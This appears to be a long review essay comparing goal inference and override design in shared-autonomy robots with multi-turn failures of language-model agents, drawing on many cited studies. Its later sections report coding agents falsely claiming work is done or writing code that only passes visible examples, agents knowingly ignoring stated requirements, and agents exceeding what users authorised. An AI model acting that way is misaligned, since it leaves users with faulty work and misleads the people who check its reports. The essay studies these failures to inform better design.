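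The measure therefore penalises an assistant that takes away a choice. But it gives the full score to a robot that does all the work after one press, even when the person values doing the task. A robot that poured the tea whenever the woman chose a cup would lose no points, although she wants to pour it herself.

Myers and colleagues tested an assistant in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook together. The assistant learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a different pot was nearly full. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the partner's reward. The partner was a program that imitated human players, and Myers and colleagues did not test the assistant with real people.

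### When keeping options open withholds help

People often want to do things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. That is not a reason for an assistant to discourage them from having a child. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, more effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the average reward a person can achieve. But one assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state, so the result has little bearing on someone who wants help to reach one particular goal.

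The same problem appeared in *Lunar Lander*. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering, because a lander in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. They suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, for example by switching to empowerment when the robot's guess about the goal has left the person stuck.

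Giving one person more options can also take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes to help one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts. The simulations don't show how often a household robot would clear one person's way by blocking someone else's.

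An assistant that waits to be asked can also fail people who find asking difficult. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 14 of 20 participants preferred asking for human help to receiving it unasked, even though they found asking hard. They were more open to unrequested help from a robot, and 11 considered it helpful. These were opinions about hypothetical help, so they don't show that participants would welcome it in practice.

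Even if a robot only offers help and lets the person decide, the offer can still feel like an intervention. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants rated how much an AI assistant had anticipated their needs. The average rating was 3.46 when it waited for a request, 5.05 when it offered help, and 5.62 when it provided help without offering first.

Five participants in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help* wanted the robot to find out each day how much help they needed, and some suggested starting with a short conversation. The woman with the teapot could then tell the robot before the guest arrives whether she wants to pour.

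## Telling inference errors from design errors

Telling a robot what the user wants can help researchers find out why its assistance failed. If the robot still fails when given the goal, a better guess would not have prevented the failure. This reasoning is valid, but its premises are hard to satisfy with a real user.

### The premises of the known-goal test

Researchers give the robot the true goal, which they know because they assigned it or the user named it. They keep everything else fixed, including how the robot plans its movements, how it shares control and what the user sees. They attribute a failure to inference only if it disappears when the robot has the true goal.

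Suppose people fail in 30 of 100 trials when the assistant has to guess which cup they want, and in 18 of 100 when the experimenter tells it. Under this test, the 12 additional failures count as inference errors. The other 18 have some other cause, such as a bad path, a robot that is hard to override, or help the person didn't want. The test can't distinguish between these causes because all of them can occur when the goal is known. Even with 100 independent trials in each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, as large as the difference.

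Keeping everything else fixed is difficult because many assistants use the goal probabilities for more than choosing a goal. *GUIDER* points out that most shared-autonomy systems couple inference tightly to control. In Jain and Argall's system, giving the robot the goal would create the largest possible gap between the probabilities and raise α to its maximum of 0.70, so the assistance would be stronger as well as better informed. A hedging robot would stop hedging if it were given the goal. To isolate the effect of the goal in a blending system, researchers could record α while the robot infers the goal and use the same values when it is given the goal.

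Experimenters can also give the assistant a list of possible goals instead of the goal itself. Belsare and colleagues gave one assistant a complete list of possible targets for some tasks and let it choose. For another task, the list contained only objects at the same height and lacked the target. Comparing complete and incomplete lists can separate failures caused by a missing goal from those caused by a wrong choice. If a complete list reduced the 30 failures to 22 and supplying the true goal reduced them to 18, missing goals would account for eight failures and wrong choices for four.

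### What a known goal does not tell the robot

Dragan and Srinivasa separate predicting which goal the user has from predicting how the user wants to move towards it. A robot that is given the goal may still not know the user's preferred path. If the robot then takes one the user dislikes, the failure is an action error, even though predicting the user's wishes better might have prevented it.

The result therefore depends on how precisely the researchers define the goal. If they tell the robot "the cup" and it grips the cup by the rim, the failure remains, but if they tell it "the cup, by the handle", the failure disappears and looks like an inference error. CASPER describes each intent as a skill and an object, such as pouring into a pan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out more detailed preferences, such as a precise path or a style of movement.

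Robots can also fail to act on a goal they have been given. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that recognising a task doesn't mean the robot can carry it out reliably under current conditions. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a user's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The model sometimes did the wrong task despite the instruction. By itself, it succeeded in only 8.3% of trials on the main user study's tasks.

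Some robot-control models have no explicit list of goals that researchers can correct. Researchers can state the goal in words, but the robot may not pursue it. For example, it may reach for a cup when told to "open the cabinet." A known-goal test of these models must therefore also check that the robot heads for the right object.

### How assistance changes the evidence

The known-goal test also assumes that the user's behaviour doesn't depend on the assistance. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this assumption by comparing their amnesic and memory-based predictors on recordings from the 2012 experiment, which included timid and aggressive help.

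Prediction was significantly less accurate when the help was aggressive (F(1,112) = 7.62, p < 0.01). Dragan and Srinivasa explain that people moved less precisely when the robot took over eagerly. Some of the difference may also come from people resisting a wrong takeover, since a movement against the robot may not point at the target. In either case, the strength of the help changed the movements that the predictor used as evidence.

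The published statistics imply that the type of help accounted for about 6% of the variation not due to other factors, while the type of predictor accounted for about 90%. The second figure is inflated because the target was always the farther object and one predictor always favoured the nearer one. The p-value may also be too low, because the 112 degrees of freedom match an analysis that treats 128 scores as independent, although they came from only eight people.

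Even a small effect of this kind can make the result of a known-goal test misleading. Suppose the same predictor is wrong in 10% of trials with timid help and 20% with aggressive help. Giving the aggressive assistant the true goal removes all the wrong guesses, so researchers may conclude that it needs a better predictor. But timid help would have prevented half of those wrong guesses with the same predictor.

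What the user sees can have a similar effect. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 25 people put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling with a robot arm. When they received feedback about the goal the robot had inferred, that goal matched their true goal significantly better and they made fewer corrections, although the inference method and the controller stayed the same. The better match suggests that people had not merely stopped challenging the robot. Showing or speaking the probabilities of several goals did not consistently improve the match further.

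Researchers can avoid this feedback by replaying recorded input, as Javdani and colleagues did when they calculated how a robot that knew the goal would have moved. A replay keeps the user's steering fixed, while a live test combines the effect of the better goal with the effect of any change in steering. Running both would show how much the user's response matters.

### When either of two changes would prevent the failure

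A wrong guess may do little harm if the user can easily override it. Suppose a task takes 40 seconds when the robot heads for the wrong cup and is hard to override, and 20 seconds in every other case. Giving the robot the right goal saves 20 seconds, so in a known-goal test the whole delay looks like an inference error. But making the robot easy to override also saves 20 seconds, even if it still guesses wrong.

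Adding the two savings gives 40 seconds, twice the actual delay. There is no correct way to divide the blame into percentages because the delay occurs only when both faults are present. Designers can fix whichever fault is easier.

Zhou and colleagues provide evidence about the override because they varied it while keeping the model and the instruction fixed. Fourteen able-bodied people each did two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them did two more with a real arm. They tried each task three times with each method and didn't know which method they were using. Whenever the user stopped steering, the model took full control. When the user steered, α followed one of three rules:

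- *Takeover* gave the user full control.
- *Equal blend* set α to 0.5.
- *Agreement* made α depend on how well the two commands matched.

The agreement rule was

α = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−6 × cosine))

where the cosine is that of the angle between the two commands. When they point the same way, α is 0.998. It is 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposed. A user who pushes directly against the model therefore gets almost full control. With equal blending, an equally strong push in the opposite direction only stops the arm.

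| Method | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

In simulation, only the agreement rule was significantly more successful than direct teleoperation. Equal blending was no more successful and was the only rule that didn't reduce workload. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task required people to push against the model for a long time. On the real arm, all three rules were significantly more successful than direct teleoperation, and equal blending did almost as well as the agreement rule.

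This is good evidence that how users override a robot can determine whether its help is useful, even when they have stated the goal. But the tests of success compared each rule with direct teleoperation, so they don't establish which of the three rules is best. The ranking also changed between simulation and the real arm, probably because the tasks differed in how much users had to oppose the robot.

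People may not want help even when they can easily override it. Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with a man who had quadriplegia and a lot of experience controlling robots. He was faster with the assistance in simulation and on the real arm, but ranked direct teleoperation first in both settings. This was only one user's preference, and it might have changed with practice, since he had no training with the assistance.

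### Testing inference separately in CASPER

CASPER's user study comes close to isolating inference in another way. Liu and colleagues compared CASPER with two older methods that used CASPER's guess about the type of action and its library of skills for carrying the action out. The differences between the three should therefore come mainly from how well they chose the object.

The three kinds of task were pouring pasta from a jar into a container, moving a toy through a door to another room, and opening several doors in different ways. The table shows how often participants finished within the time limit.

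| Task | Direct teleoperation | Distance-based method | Bayesian method | CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta (3 steps) | 75.0% | 8.3% | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| Toy (5 steps) | 79.2% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 91.2% |
| Doors (2 steps each) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 91.2% |

Small errors add up in tasks like these. An assistant that gets each step right 80% of the time would get five in a row right only 33% of the time. Participants could correct some mistakes, but corrections took time.

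Liu and colleagues also tested inference without letting the robot act. They recorded short segments of people steering and counted a prediction as correct only if both the skill and the object were right. CASPER was more accurate than the older methods, which often chose whatever object the gripper was approaching. In one example, those methods predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener instead of a pan.

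In the accuracy test, marking the gripper and its direction of movement in the images raised CASPER's accuracy by 5.7 points on average. Without these marks, CASPER still beat the older methods by more than 10 points, so most of its advantage came from elsewhere, probably from the model's general knowledge about objects. Accuracy also rose with the length of the recording, but levelled off at about 100 time steps. Liu and colleagues used that length in the user study because a longer recording would have meant more work for the user with little gain.

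Together, the two tests are good evidence that better inference explains much of CASPER's advantage over the older methods. The accuracy test rules out differences in execution, and the user study shows that better guesses matter when people do whole tasks. But recorded segments can't show how people change their steering after the robot makes a mistake. Neither test included a robot that knew the right object, so they don't show how many of CASPER's remaining failures were due to inference.

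Some of those failures had causes other than inference errors. In the appendix, one participant commented, "Although the robot knew what I was going to do, it sometimes failed". The failure left the robot in a state that was harder to control. An accuracy test would count the robot's guess as correct here, although its help made the participant's task harder. Other participants found the robot slow to respond or clumsy at pressing buttons and tapping cards.

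### SAPS, CASPER and the particle filter

Fu and colleagues compared SAPS and CASPER with direct teleoperation and their own particle-filter assistant. Each of the 12 participants used all four methods. They told SAPS their goal aloud, while CASPER and the particle-filter assistant had to infer it.

| | SAPS | CASPER | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | The user says it | Inferred | Inferred |
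| How the robot acts | Combines its commands with the user's | Takes over once the user's intent is confirmed | Helps with α at 0.1 once a goal's probability exceeds 0.8 |
| Learns from corrections during the study | No | No | Yes |
| Users' complaint | It often resisted them | It kept interrupting with wrong goals | None reported |

Eight participants ranked SAPS last. The complaint about it shows that users can struggle with an assistant even when it has been told the goal. They may have struggled because the model did the wrong task, took a path they disliked or was hard to override. The complaint about CASPER concerns both a wrong guess and the decision to interrupt people with it. CASPER's higher accuracy in Liu and colleagues' study doesn't contradict this complaint, because the robots, tasks and underlying models were different.

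Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the particle-filter assistant and one preferred direct teleoperation, although the assistant's only measured advantage over direct teleoperation was less joystick time.

The particle-filter assistant was faster and more successful than SAPS and CASPER on the tasks for which the researchers had prepared all three. It inferred the goal more accurately than CASPER, but this can't explain the whole difference, because the assistants also shared control differently. Suppose both inferred the wrong goal in 30% of tasks, and each error delayed the user by 10 seconds when CASPER took over but by only one second when the particle-filter assistant pulled at an α of 0.1. The average delay per task would be three seconds with CASPER and 0.3 seconds with the particle-filter assistant, even though their inference was equally accurate.

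On tasks the robot had not been prepared for, the new assistant also learned from the user. Participants had to complete the first attempt entirely by direct teleoperation. The assistant then used the recorded movements to write code for the task, and by the third attempt the success rate was 100%, compared with about 67% for SAPS. However, participants repeated these tasks three times only with the new assistant, so their own practice may have contributed to the improvement.

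Researchers could test how much the better inference helped by giving CASPER's guesses to an assistant with α at 0.1 and the particle filter's guesses to one that takes over completely. If the particle filter's guesses led to better results under both rules, the inference would explain some of the improvement. If results depended only on the rule, the low α would be the better explanation.

### Whom users blame

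Users can report that a robot frustrated them, but they often can't tell why it failed. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, for example, eight participants failed to pick up the intended bite in at least one trial with full autonomy, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen failed at least once under direct teleoperation, but only two commented on their own performance.

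Some of the other participants said that the system "seemed off for some reason" or didn't do what they intended. Under direct teleoperation, the robot was not guessing or adding movement, so these failures can't have been inference errors. The participants may still have been partly right to blame the system, since switching modes with a two-axis joystick is difficult. One participant blamed the joystick, and another blamed the angle from which they saw the plate.

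With both forms of shared control, participants did not blame the system even for its own mistakes, such as misaligning the fork. Javdani and colleagues think this was because they had some control over the movement. The participants' comments show that blame can depend on the control method as well as on the actual cause, but the comments were voluntary and came from small groups, so they don't measure how often people blame a robot.

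Participants' comments in CASPER's study are similarly hard to interpret. Some thought the distance-based assistant inferred their intent acceptably but often failed to carry it out. Yet that assistant used the same skills as CASPER, which participants generally found reliable. When a robot chooses the wrong object and reaches for it, the user can mistake the wrong choice for clumsiness.

Ratings can be misleading for the same reason. Fu and colleagues' participants rated the particle-filter assistant as better than SAPS at inferring their goals, although they had told SAPS what they wanted. They may have judged whether the robot's movements matched their wishes, which also depends on its planning and on how it shares control. Researchers can therefore learn more from questions about inference if they compare the answers with a record of the goals the robot inferred.

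### Crossing the goal with the override

A more informative experiment would independently vary the robot's goal and how easy the robot is to override. In each trial, the robot would head for either the cup assigned to the participant or the wrong cup, and overriding it would be either easy or hard, which makes four conditions. The robot's planner, its speed and the display would stay the same.

Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 experiment was an early version of this design, with right and wrong predictions and two strengths of help. But aggressive help did more of the task when the prediction was right and was harder to correct when the prediction was wrong. The new experiment should therefore keep the strength of the help constant until the user objects.

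For example, α could start at 0.4 in every trial. In the hard condition, it would stay at 0.4, so a full push against the robot would move the hand at only a fifth of full speed. In the easy condition, the same push would reduce α to 0, so the hand would move at full speed in the user's direction. Each participant would also do the task by direct teleoperation.

The table shows four possible patterns of results, with invented average times in seconds.

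| Right goal, easy override | Right goal, hard override | Wrong goal, easy override | Wrong goal, hard override | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 | Wrong guesses cause the delay, and this override doesn't help |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 35 | Either a right guess or an easy override prevents the delay |
| 20 | 35 | 20 | 35 | Users oppose something other than the goal, such as the path |
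| 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | Neither the goal nor the override explains the delay |

The first pattern would suggest improving the inference, but it could also occur because people notice the wrong goal too late to use the override. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a display that shows the inferred goal. If the delay then disappeared in the easy condition, the display would have made the override useful.

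In the third pattern, people need the override even when the robot has the right goal. Improving the path might remove that need, but better goal inference would not. The fourth pattern requires a comparison with direct teleoperation. If people also take 35 seconds without assistance, the robot isn't saving them any time. If they take 20 seconds, the robot is slowing them down for a reason that all four conditions share, such as a poor planner.

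People may dislike help even when it makes them faster, so researchers can't tell from completion times whether help was unwanted. At the end of an experiment, they could let participants choose between direct teleoperation and a robot that participants know will head for the right cup and yield when they push against it. Participants who still choose direct teleoperation probably want to steer themselves.

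The wrong goal should also be fairly rare, perhaps one trial in five. If the robot were wrong half the time, participants might stop trusting it and resist even when it was right. But the rarer wrong goals are, the more trials the experiment needs. Even with equal numbers of trials in every condition, measuring how the override's effect depends on the goal takes about four times as many total trials as measuring the difference between two conditions with the same precision. It needs twice as many trials per condition, and there are four conditions instead of two.

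This experiment would measure how much harm a wrong guess does, but not how often the robot guesses wrong. To measure that, researchers would need another condition in which the robot uses its own predictor. If a wrong guess adds 15 seconds and occurs in 10% of trials, the average delay is 1.5 seconds per trial. A poor path that adds five seconds to every trial would be the more important problem, even though people might complain more about the wrong guesses.

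## The same failures in language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a request in words and carries it out with software tools, for example by editing files, querying a database or ordering a delivery. Its evidence about the goal is the request and whatever the person adds later. People often leave out details, so the agent has to infer them, much as a robot infers a target from the first few pushes of a joystick.

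Premature commitment recurs clearly in experiments with language models, but the evidence for some of the other failures is only an analogy. Most of the experiments use simulated users and check whether the final answer is right, so they provide little evidence about how people react to the help.

### Answering before the request is complete

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete requests from existing tests into pieces. The requests covered code, database queries, calls to software services, school maths, table captions and summaries. The first piece gave the general aim, and each of the others added one detail.

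In one maths problem, a boy needs 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until he is ready. A model that answers before it learns about the melting might say three hours, and would later have to drop its assumption that snowballs last.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on complete requests and on the same requests split into pieces, running each model ten times on each request. For the split requests, another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The models scored 39% lower on average with the split requests than with the complete ones. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 for code and from 93.0 to 46.0 for database queries. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about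 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model could solve a split request in one conversation and fail it in the next.

In the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the earliest fifth of the messages scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answering early may not have caused the lower scores, because models may have done so mainly on problems where the missing details were hard to notice.

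But early assumptions do seem to have persisted. Correct programs written from split requests were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from complete requests. Laban and colleagues think the models kept building on earlier attempts without discarding the assumptions in them.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests this explanation more directly by removing the model's own earlier replies from the conversation. On split maths problems, removing them restored part of the lost performance. The user's messages stayed the same, so at least some of the loss came from what the model had already written.

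Starting a task early can be harmless. Two models translated a German document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. A translated sentence usually remains useful whatever comes next, just as moving forward helps a robot when both cups are ahead. An early answer does more harm when one new detail changes the whole solution.

The simulation was unrealistic in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that they counted the best answer in each conversation, so a model had several attempts at a split request but only one at a request given in full. They expect larger losses with real users, who may never supply some of the details. However, a real user can point out a mistake or start again, while the simulated user mainly revealed the next piece. People also rarely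 give one detail at a time, but in a smaller test with two models, performance fell even when the request was split across only two messages.

### Results with newer models

The problem persists in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

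The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks. The article describes a comparison with the pieces joined in one message, while the original 39% drop was measured against the complete request. Measured against the joined pieces, the original drop would have been about 36%.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance when questions that require combining several facts are given in pieces, whether or not the model can search for relevant documents. The search method that performed best on complete questions had the largest drop.

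*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied users who withdraw or replace parts of a request. The researchers tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 125 tasks. The conversations contained plausible conditions that the user later withdrew. The researchers included a condition only if obeying it would change whether the answer counted as correct.

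When the models received the final request directly, they gave fully correct answers to 58% to 64% of the tasks. In the conversations with the most changes, this fell to 18% to 26%. These conversations are extreme, since comparable ones in a larger set built the same way averaged 37 turns. But even in the conversations with the fewest changes, every model did worse than when it received the final request directly, with 29% to 45% of answers fully correct.

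Changes to the request lowered scores more than the length of the conversation did. In a control test, the simulated user stated the final request at the start and then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when the request came in a single message and 0.469 in an equally long conversation where the request changed.

The evidence is weaker for agents that act as they go. Zhang and colleagues also tested one model in a simulated environment where it used tools for tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. When the user didn't restate the final request, the model's partial-credit score fell by 0.103, but the share of tasks it fully completed did not change.

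### When the model knows the final request

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. It proposes that a separate component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions before the model works on them. Rewriting them this way significantly reduced the drop, which suggests that inference errors cause part of it.

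Zhang and colleagues came close to a known-goal test by giving the model the true final request along with the conversation. They compared this with a tracker that estimated which parts of the request were still valid.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation and the tracker's estimate of the final request | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true final request | 0.549 |
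| The true final request in a single message | 0.778 |

Supplying the true request closed 0.182 of the 0.411 gap, or about 44%. The rest of the gap is not strictly an inference error, because the model had been given the right goal. Laban and colleagues found something similar when they split a request across a conversation and restated every piece at the end. The restatement raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 93.0 when it received the complete request at the start.

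A robot that learns halfway through that the person wants cup B can turn round. But a language model's earlier text and the user's withdrawn wishes stay in its input and can influence everything it writes afterwards. The known-goal test therefore gives different results depending on whether the model starts a new conversation or continues the old one.

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to help polish a memo for a review. The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant accepts this and adds the causes, but the memo still plays down the failure as it would for a board.

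Lin and colleagues call this early posterior collapse, because the assistant behaves as if one interpretation were certain before the evidence justified it. The user's explanation should then have reduced the probability of a board meeting to almost 0. A clear sentence should correct a language model faster than opposing pushes correct a robot, but the old interpretation can still shape the output.

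Their experiment presented the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and in 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 55.4% and 45.7%, respectively. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for recent information could explain some of the difference. Explicitly telling the model to abandon its earlier interpretation reduced the remaining traces of it, which supports their account. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, and both models are older than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested.

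### Not noticing that something is missing

A language model has no fixed goal set, so the problem of a missing goal applies only by analogy. When an agent builds the wrong thing, its output doesn't show whether it never considered the right interpretation or considered it and chose another.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested whether agents recognise when they don't know enough, using incomplete versions of the programming tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The models struggled to tell complete requests from incomplete ones. But when they interacted with the user about an incomplete request, they obtained vital information and performed up to 74% better than when working alone.

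An incomplete request can look complete, just as a push towards the unlisted spoon can look like a push towards cup A. If a user asks an agent to add the date to every invoice, the agent may use the date of issue when the user meant the date of delivery. The request looks complete, so an agent that asks questions only when it notices a gap would not ask which date the user meant.

### Undoing the agent's work

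A joystick user can simply push back, but someone working with a coding agent has to find the wrong assumption, explain what should change, and check that the rest of the program still works.

The last step matters because an agent can break one thing while changing another. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks, each with eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. If each of the seven changes after the first turn carried the same risk, that risk would be about 7% to 17%.

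Users had not asked for this behaviour to disappear, but its loss isn't necessarily an inference error. The model may have understood both the old and new requirements and written code that met only the new one, which would be an action error. The losses were concentrated in requests to handle errors and to accept a wider range of inputs. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, so current agents may do better.

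Every correction by the user is also a change, so repairing a wrong assumption can cause a new fault. Wrong assumptions may also be harder to remove from code than from other text. Lin and colleagues scored tasks for traces of the abandoned interpretation, and coding tasks averaged 0.256, compared with 0.125 for writing and 0.141 for planning. They suggest that early assumptions get built into a program's data formats and the connections between its parts.

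These results make it plausible that agents are hard to override, but neither study measured how much time or effort people spent on repairs, so the comparison with a robot that is hard to push back is still only an analogy.

### Work that looks finished

Users of a coding agent can read what it has written, but its account of the work may be wrong. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to create, modify and improve other software agents. None came close to delivering everything requested. Common failures included programs that worked only on the examples the agent could see, code that looked complete but had little working functionality, and unsupported claims that the job was done.

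Lin and colleagues' memo example involves a similar mismatch, because the assistant accepts the correction but doesn't fully apply it. In both cases, the user has some reason to think the agent understood the request and carried it out.

When a robot has poor legibility, users have too little information about what it intends. A plausible but false report from an agent could be worse, because it gives users a reason to stop checking. Neither study measured whether people were misled. Researchers could test this by showing some users a list of the agent's assumptions and the files it plans to change, then measuring whether they notice a mistake sooner than users who see only its summary.

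### Leaving decisions to the programmer

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce unwanted help with code. They trained an assistant to complete only what a programmer would predictably write, using an empowerment objective adapted from earlier work on games. The assistant should stop where the next choice becomes uncertain and leave that choice to the programmer.

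To create training examples, they cut existing programs at random points and kept the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

where a language model estimates the probability and η is a threshold the designers choose. In the user study, η was 4, so a continuation needed a probability above 1/16, or about 0.06. Suppose the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which makes their combined probability 0.65. In the piece after that, the programmer chooses how to sort some data, and its probability is 0.05. Including it would lower the total to 0.03, so the example ends before it.

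This method doesn't require human ratings or a guess about the programmer's goal. But predictability is only a rough guide to whether a choice matters. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference, and a predictable line can contain a decision the programmer cares about. Ellis and colleagues' mathematics allows for this, since the uncertainty of the programmer's next input sets only an upper limit on how much that input can affect the program.

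In the study, eighteen people each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same small language model without the special training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
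| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

In 14 of 18 cases (78%, p = 0.015), participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The differences in acceptance and deletion were also significant. The figures imply that people accepted somewhat fewer suggestions from the trained assistant (about 17, compared with 21) but rejected far fewer (about 191, compared with 312).

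The number of deleted characters directly measures how much of an assistant's work users undo. But the trained assistant also made shorter suggestions, which left less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of each suggestion from the trained assistant and about 16% of each from the other. The result therefore shows that people had less text to remove, but not that more of what they accepted was right.

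It is also unclear why participants preferred the trained assistant. Only 61% rated its suggestions as more relevant, and the difference was not significant. They may have wanted to make the important decisions themselves, as Ellis and colleagues intended, or they may have liked fewer interruptions. A third assistant that made equally few and short suggestions, but chose them without regard to predictability, would help separate these explanations.

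The study didn't examine whether participants would have preferred to work without an assistant. The trained assistant completes routine code, so it would still give unwanted help to a student who wants to practise writing such code. Participants could also decline each suggestion before it changed anything, so the results may not apply to agents that complete whole tasks.

### Knowing the requirement and departing from it

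An agent may also understand a request and still not follow it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases in which a coding agent considers a solution that meets a requirement but chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it treats as good enough. For example, a user might ask for a program that works offline, and the agent might consider storing the data locally but use an online service because it is simpler to set up.

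This is an action error. Better goal inference would not prevent it, and repeating the requirement might not either, because the agent had already taken it into account. Wang and Zhang instead make the agent report such choices with its reasons and then check each one against the request. In tests with five language models and two kinds of agent, this raised the first-attempt success rate by an average of 5.09% on one set of programming tasks and 7.06% on the hard part of another.

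Extra checking can also catch misreadings and ordinary bugs, so the improvement doesn't show how often agents knowingly depart from a request. But the method outperformed the best of three other self-correction methods by 3.98% on the first set of tasks, which suggests that asking specifically about such choices helps.

The same distinction applies when an agent does more than its user authorised. The agent may have misread the limits of the request, which is an inference error, or it may have understood them and exceeded them, which better inference would not prevent.

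### Checking an agent that works alone

A joystick user watches the arm move and can correct it many times a second, but an agent may finish dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work. Until then, the agent is like a robot with α at 1, and the user can't make small corrections the way a joystick user can by pushing slightly in another direction.

The amount of work lost to a wrong assumption depends on how often the user checks. Suppose an agent makes two wrong assumptions in 100 steps, each equally likely at any step, and has to redo everything from the mistake to the next check. If the user checks every 20 steps, the agent redoes an average of 10.5 steps per mistake. If the user checks every five steps, it redoes an average of three. Checking every five steps saves 15 steps in total but requires 15 more checks, so it is worthwhile only if a check takes less effort than redoing a step.

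When work is easy to reverse, letting the agent continue is often better than stopping for a check, because redoing a step may take the agent seconds while a check takes the user minutes. This assumes that the user will notice the mistake at the next check, which is less likely if the agent wrongly reports that everything works.

The calculation doesn't apply to actions that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. The user has to check these before the agent acts. An agent could work freely on a draft and stop only before sending it, so the user would check once instead of 20 times.

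Such checks are easier in language than with a joystick. A person choosing between two cups in a line can just say "the one at the back." Users can also tell an agent what to leave alone, which is hard to express by steering. Before changing the invoices, the agent could ask whether the user means the date of issue or the date of delivery.

Asking early also avoids having to correct an assumption later. In a small controlled test, Lin and colleagues had the model resolve the ambiguity before it wrote its response, which eliminated both the wrong commitments and the traces they left. The test was too small to show how well this would work with real users, who may find the questions annoying or not yet know the answers.

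If an agent has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking it to summarise everything the user has requested, then starting a new conversation with the summary. The user should read the summary first, since it may repeat the agent's wrong assumption. A new conversation removes the agent's earlier answers from its input, but it does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.
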